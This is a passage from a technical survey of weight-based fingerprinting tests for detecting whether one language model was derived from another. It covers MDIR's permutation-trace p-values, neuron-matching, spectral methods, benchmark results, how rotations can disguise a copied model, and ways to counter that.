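Zhu and colleagues' test does not require estimating R. The MLP blocks of most recent models have two input matrices, called gate and up, and each neuron has its own weights in both. The test runs both models on the same text, matches their neurons once by gate outputs and once by up outputs, and measures how well the two matchings agree. Rotating the residual stream leaves both sets of outputs unchanged. If one model is derived from the other, both matchings pair each neuron with the same counterpart. There is no reason to expect chance matches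 from one matrix to recur in the other, so the second matching serves as a held-out check on the first.

The test could give a false positive if separately trained models learned the same neurons. To check this, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same data, with different initial weights and data order. They applied this test and three others after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The p-values ranged from 0.027 to 0.93, which is normal for 16 results from unrelated models. The lowest came from the neuron-matching test at the last checkpoint. Because 18 billion tokens is a short training run for a model this size, the experiment would be worth repeating with fully trained models.

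None of these studies reports the cosine similarity between held-out rows of two independently trained language models' embedding tables after a Procrustes rotation. This would be easy to measure with the nine Pythia models, since their weights are public and they share a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For unrelated tables with d = 512, the similarity would be about 0.09 on the rows used for the fit and about 0 on held-out rows. The held-out results for the 36 pairs of models would show how much similarity to expect without copying, at least for small models trained on the same text.

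## Released models and the statistical test for common origin

An investigator normally needs a set of independent models for comparison to judge whether a fit is suspiciously good. Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR (Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction), avoids this by testing whether the estimated rotation R̂ is unusually close to a reordering of the coordinates. Two independent models should give an R̂ with no recognisable pattern, so the investigator can calculate a p-value from theory alone.

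### The embedding test

1. Take the rows of E and E' for all tokens that both vocabularies contain, and compute R̂, the polar factor of EᵀE'.
2. Find the permutation matrix P for which c = tr(PᵀR̂) is largest. This means choosing one entry from every row and column of R̂ so that their sum is as large as possible, which is a task for the Hungarian algorithm.
3. Compute the bound p ≤ d! · exp(−c²/2).

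An unaltered copy gives R̂ = I and c = d. A copy with reordered coordinates also gives c = d, and P shows the new order.

### Where the formula comes from

The null hypothesis is that R̂ is Haar-random. The previous section proved this for Gaussian tables, but the same argument applies to trained tables only if training treats all directions alike.

If R̂ is Haar-random, so is PᵀR̂ for any fixed permutation P, so every permutation has the same chance of giving a large trace. The trace of a Haar-random rotation is nearly a standard normal variable, but the known error of that approximation is far larger than the tiny probabilities needed here. Zhang and Goldstein therefore work with the eigenvalues, which come in pairs at angles θ and −θ, so the trace is twice the sum of the cosines. The cosines are distributed like charged particles that repel each other on the interval from −1 to 1. A large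 trace requires crowding the particles towards 1, and from the energy this takes, the probability of a trace of at least c is roughly exp(−c²/2) for c up to d/2. Beyond d/2 the probability falls even faster.

Their theorem describes the limit of large d, but the bound holds for every d. The odd moments of the trace are zero. The moment of order 2k counts the independent rotation-invariant ways to combine 2k vectors. Pairing the vectors up and taking dot products produces all of them, and there are 1·3·5·…·(2k − 1) pairings, which is exactly the corresponding moment of a standard normal variable. The average of exp(c · tr R̂) is therefore at most exp(c²/2), and Markov's inequality gives

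P(tr R̂ ≥ c) ≤ exp(c²/2) / exp(c²) = exp(−c²/2)

The factor d! is needed because the investigator picks the best of d! permutations. The chance that at least one of them reaches c is at most d! times the chance that a single one does. This Bonferroni correction is conservative because many permutations share most of their entries.

For d = 896, ln(d!) is about 5,199. The bound drops below 1 at c = √(2 · 5,199) ≈ 102.0 and reaches 0.001 at 102.04, so the result changes abruptly from no evidence to strong evidence. A random rotation typically reaches about 90, so the conservative correction reduces the test's sensitivity only slightly. In the tokenizer experiment, the second checkpoint had c = 179.6, so c²/2 is 16,128, and subtracting 5,199 leaves 10,929. Dividing by ln 10 gives about 4,746, so the p-value is about 10⁻⁴⁷⁴⁶, which Zhang and Goldstein report as 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰.

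| Hidden dimension d | Trace needed for significance | Share of the maximum | Largest possible trace for a Hadamard rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 896 | 102 | 11% | 30 |
| 2,048 | 165 | 8% | 45 |
| 4,096 | 245 | 6% | 64 |

Wider models are easier to link, because the required trace grows more slowly than d. The last column matters for rotated copies, discussed below.

### What a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ assumes

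Such a p-value is the chance of the observed trace if R̂ is Haar-random, not the chance that the accusation is wrong. An investigator might load the wrong file, the two developers might have started from the same random seed, or a developer might have reused only a public embedding table and trained all the layers from scratch. Each of these is far more likely than one in 10⁴⁷⁵⁰. The p-value also doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third.

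The Haar assumption is doubtful for models trained with Adam, which favours some coordinates over others. If a few coordinates play the same special role in every model, the search over permutations can match them even across unrelated models. Each matched pair adds at most 1 to c, so at d = 896 about a dozen could raise a typical random value of 90 to the threshold, but not to 179.6. A result just above the threshold is therefore much weaker evidence of common origin than its p-value implies, though a result far above it is hard to explain this way.

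Zhu and colleagues' test makes weaker assumptions than MDIR. They shuffle the hidden units of one model many times and check how often a shuffled version resembles the other model as much as the original does. The p-value is exact if the initialization and the training rule treat all hidden units alike, as Adam does. They applied tests of this kind to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on an additional 750 billion tokens. But the test relies on the units still being in their original order, so someone hiding a model's origin can defeat it by shuffling them. MDIR searches over all orders but requires the stronger Haar assumption.

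Error rates measured on real models can never be as small as MDIR's p-values. A comparison with n independent control models cannot give a p-value below 1/(n + 1), which is 0.125 for seven controls.

### Results on released models

Zhang and Goldstein tested MDIR on LeaFBench, a 2025 benchmark by Shao and colleagues that contains related and unrelated language models. The AUC in the table is the probability that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated pair. The last column gives the share of related pairs detected at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs.

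| Method | Accuracy | AUC | Related pairs found at 1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.812 | 0.798 | 0.374 |
| REEF | 0.892 | 0.896 | 0.634 |
| HuRef | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| PDF | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| MDIR | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

MDIR improves only slightly on PDF, which compares simple statistics of the weights from layer to layer. MDIR's main advantage on this benchmark is that it needs no tuned threshold, since any cut-off between 0.001 and 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ gives the same classification.

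They also compared 25 other models with one another, and the test identified every known relationship. It linked Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 8B, the model Meta pruned to make it, with p = 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸. The 1B model has half as many coordinates as the 8B model, and a plot of R̂ shows a slanted line where about every second coordinate of the 8B model survives. They compared layers and traced the 16 layers of the 1B model to layers 0–5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 20, 23, 26 and 29–31 of the 8B model. Zhu and colleagues also identified the source of each layer with their neuron-matching test.

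The test linked Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B to Qwen1.5-1.8B with p = 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹. Its developers had upcycled the smaller model, meaning they expanded it into a mixture-of-experts model and continued training. Inverting the formula with d = 2,048 gives a trace of about 1,300, or a normalised trace of 0.63. The evidence of a link is overwhelming, but R̂ is still about 51 degrees off for a typical direction.

The test found no significant link between DeepSeek-V3-Base and Kimi-K2-Instruct, which Zhang and Goldstein list as independently developed. They also compared the layers of Llama 3.1 8B with those of Qwen3-8B-Base, another pair with no known link. MDIR showed only noise, while REEF gave some pairs of layers a similarity above 0.9.

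### A dense rotation defeats the embedding test

Almost none of these models had been rotated. According to Zhang and Goldstein, even the transformations inside the attention heads are the identity for every model in LeaFBench. The embedding test could not have linked a densely rotated copy, so its successes provide no evidence about such copies.

If someone rotates an exact copy of a model with d = 896 by a Haar-random R, Procrustes alignment recovers R perfectly, but c is only about 90 and the test result is not significant. This is because the test uses only the form of R̂, not how well R̂ fits.

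Hadamard rotations do even worse because their entries all have size 1/√d, which keeps c from exceeding √d. Meta's SpinQuant versions of Llama 3.2 should therefore look unrelated to the originals in this test if their learned rotations stayed close to Hadamard matrices.

The published search also misses sign flips, because it covers only reorderings of the coordinates. Reversing the sign of the whole residual stream leaves the outputs unchanged, even with learned gains. For an exact copy, this reversal makes R̂ = −I, and the best permutation then has a trace of 0. The investigator can fix this by running the search on the absolute values of the entries and multiplying the p-value by 2ᵈ to account for the possible sign choices. At d = 896, this raises the threshold only from 102 to 108.

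### Testing the layers with the estimated rotation

If the embedding test finds nothing, Zhang and Goldstein keep the unrounded R̂ and continue with the layers. For a value matrix W_V in the reference model and W_V' in the examined one, they compute the polar factor of

W_Vᵀ R̂ W_V'

This estimates how the columns of the two matrices correspond once R̂ has removed the rotation of the residual stream. They search for the closest permutation of the columns, calculate the p-value as before, and multiply it by the number of layers. Doing this for every pair of layers shows which layers correspond. They then repeat the test on the query, key and MLP matrices of the matched layers.

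This stage can detect a densely rotated copy because the neurons and attention channels have an order of their own, which a rotation of the residual stream does not touch. If a concealer finally applies a dense rotation Q, the estimate becomes R̂Q and the value matrix becomes QᵀW_V'. The product is then

W_Vᵀ R̂Q QᵀW_V' = W_Vᵀ R̂ W_V'

so the result of the test is exactly the same as without Q. Both models need their gains folded into the weights first.

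The thresholds are far below the maximum possible trace. In Llama 3.1 8B, the value matrix has 1,024 columns, so the trace can be at most 1,024, and the threshold is about 110. The MLP's up matrix has 14,336 neurons but only 4,096 dimensions, which limits the trace to 4,096, and the threshold is about 496.

The Haar assumption is less well supported for the layers than for the embeddings, because the attention matrices of independent models showed block patterns in the seed experiment, although the p-values were not significant. If a result for the layers is borderline, the investigator should run the same test on independent models of similar design.

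A concealer can also easily disguise the values by applying an invertible matrix C inside each head and undoing it in the output matrix W_O. For an exact copy, the product above then becomes W_VᵀW_V C, whose polar factor is generally far from a permutation. Zhang and Goldstein leave the general case to future work. Because they use the value matrices to match layers, a concealer who combines a dense rotation with a dense C can defeat their published layer-matching step.

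Other matrices are harder to hide. With rotary position embeddings, the concealer can rotate the keys only within pairs of coordinates. Even with random angles, each pair adds about 1.03 on average to the trace of the best permutation. The key matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has 512 pairs, so its trace is about 527, nearly five times the threshold. The activation function prevents the concealer from mixing neurons in the MLP's gate matrix. The investigator can therefore match layers by keys or MLP weights, and check the values through the product W_V W_O, where C cancels.

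### Statistics that need no estimate of the rotation

Some fingerprints avoid estimating R altogether by using the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, in which changes inside the heads cancel. Rotating the residual stream multiplies each product by Rᵀ on the left and R on the right, which leaves its singular values unchanged.

In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) base their method, GhostSpec, on these two sets of singular values. They keep the largest values in each layer, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and measure the mean squared difference between two models' values along the best alignment of their layers. On 55 pairs of models, the two versions of GhostSpec reached F1 scores of 0.987 and 0.973, where 1 means that a method finds all related pairs and raises no false alarms. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best score on those same 55 pairs, so performance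 on new models may be lower. One unrelated model, OPT-6.7B, got a similarity of 0.50 to Llama 2 7B, which means its distance was almost exactly the reference value that their formula uses to separate related from unrelated models.

In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) use the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and the eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K. They prove that neither changes if a concealer reorders the residual stream and applies invertible matrices inside attention. Their proof requires only that the permutation matrix be orthogonal, so it extends to dense rotations. They also warn that an accuser can fake similarity in HuRef by choosing which tokens to compare. SELF prevents this by using no input text.

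The proofs for GhostSpec and SELF leave out the normalization gains. A dense rotation requires folding these gains into the weight matrices, which changes the matrices' singular values. The investigator must therefore fold the gains of both models before computing either fingerprint.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares two models using the matrix product W_in W_out from each MLP block. Reordering the neurons doesn't change this product. In trained models the product has a large component along the identity matrix, even when the models are independent, so the test subtracts that component and averages the cosine similarity of the remainders over the blocks. Against Llama 2 7B, its chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna 0.996 and CodeLlama 0.336, while seven independently trained models scored at most 0.0004.

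A dense rotation destroys this signal, as Thakur and Khoury acknowledge. It turns the remainder into a matrix whose similarity to the original is typically about 1/d, or 0.0002 at d = 4,096, so the two models look independent. The trace survives the rotation, but in their test it had an AUC of only 0.417 on its own, worse than guessing. They consider this weakness unimportant because learned gains prevent such rotations and they know of no widely used model without them. However, quantization tools routinely fold the gains, which removes this obstacle.

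Procrustes alignment can repair this method. The investigator can use R̂ to rotate the examined model's product back before comparing the remainders, without matching neurons. If R̂ is inaccurate, the similarity is multiplied by roughly the square of the normalised trace. About 40% of the similarity would remain at 0.63, the value for Qwen1.5-MoE, and about 13% at 0.36, the value in the tokenizer experiment. Both results would be far above the independent models' scores.

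Activation-based fingerprints can also be vulnerable to rotation. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) identifies groups of coordinates that become active together and compares their average activity between models. This gave a score of 0.949 for Llama 2 7B and its chat version. Reordering the coordinates leaves the groups intact, but a dense rotation would mix each group with all the other coordinates.

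A fingerprint that is unchanged by rotation doesn't require an estimate of R, but it discards a lot of information. A layer has at most a few thousand singular values, while its weights have millions of entries that could be compared after rotating back. Two unrelated models can also have similar singular values because their sizes and training settings are similar. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), which tests the spectra of MLP gate matrices on 29 pairs, lists such collisions in large model registries as an open problem. A match in singular values also can't show which neurons correspond, or whether the remaining differences look like rounding or further training.

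The dispute over Pangu-Pro-MoE shows the limit of comparing spectra. Wang and colleagues found that its attention spectra were most similar to those of Qwen2.5-14B and a model fine-tuned from it. They call this a potential connection that needs further evidence. A map that aligned the individual weights of Pangu-Pro-MoE and Qwen2.5-14B would be much stronger evidence of a common origin than similar spectra.

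### Missing detection rates for rotated copies

None of these studies applies a dense rotation to a range of fine-tuned models and reports how often a method detects the common origin. Yukhimchuk and colleagues rotated fine-tuned models but measured how many tokens an attacker could recover. Zhu and colleagues applied six transformations that preserve a model's outputs, including a rotation. Their neuron-matching test still detected the common origin after all six, while HuRef's comparison did not. This shows that detection is possible but doesn't give a detection rate across many models.

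The other tests used weaker disguises, which leave the coordinates of the residual stream unchanged. Wang and colleagues rotated and rescaled weights inside attention, and also shuffled MLP neurons. Thakur and Khoury shuffled and rescaled neurons.

Measuring the missing rate would take little work, because a rotation applied last doesn't affect the layer test. An experimenter could fold the gains of the models in LeaFBench, run the layer test with the unrounded R̂ in every case, and count how many related and unrelated pairs it flags. The resulting rates would apply to every dense rotation, though not to copies trained further after rotation. Zhang and Goldstein's layer results don't provide these rates, because their algorithm replaces R̂ with the exact permutation whenever the embedding test succeeds.
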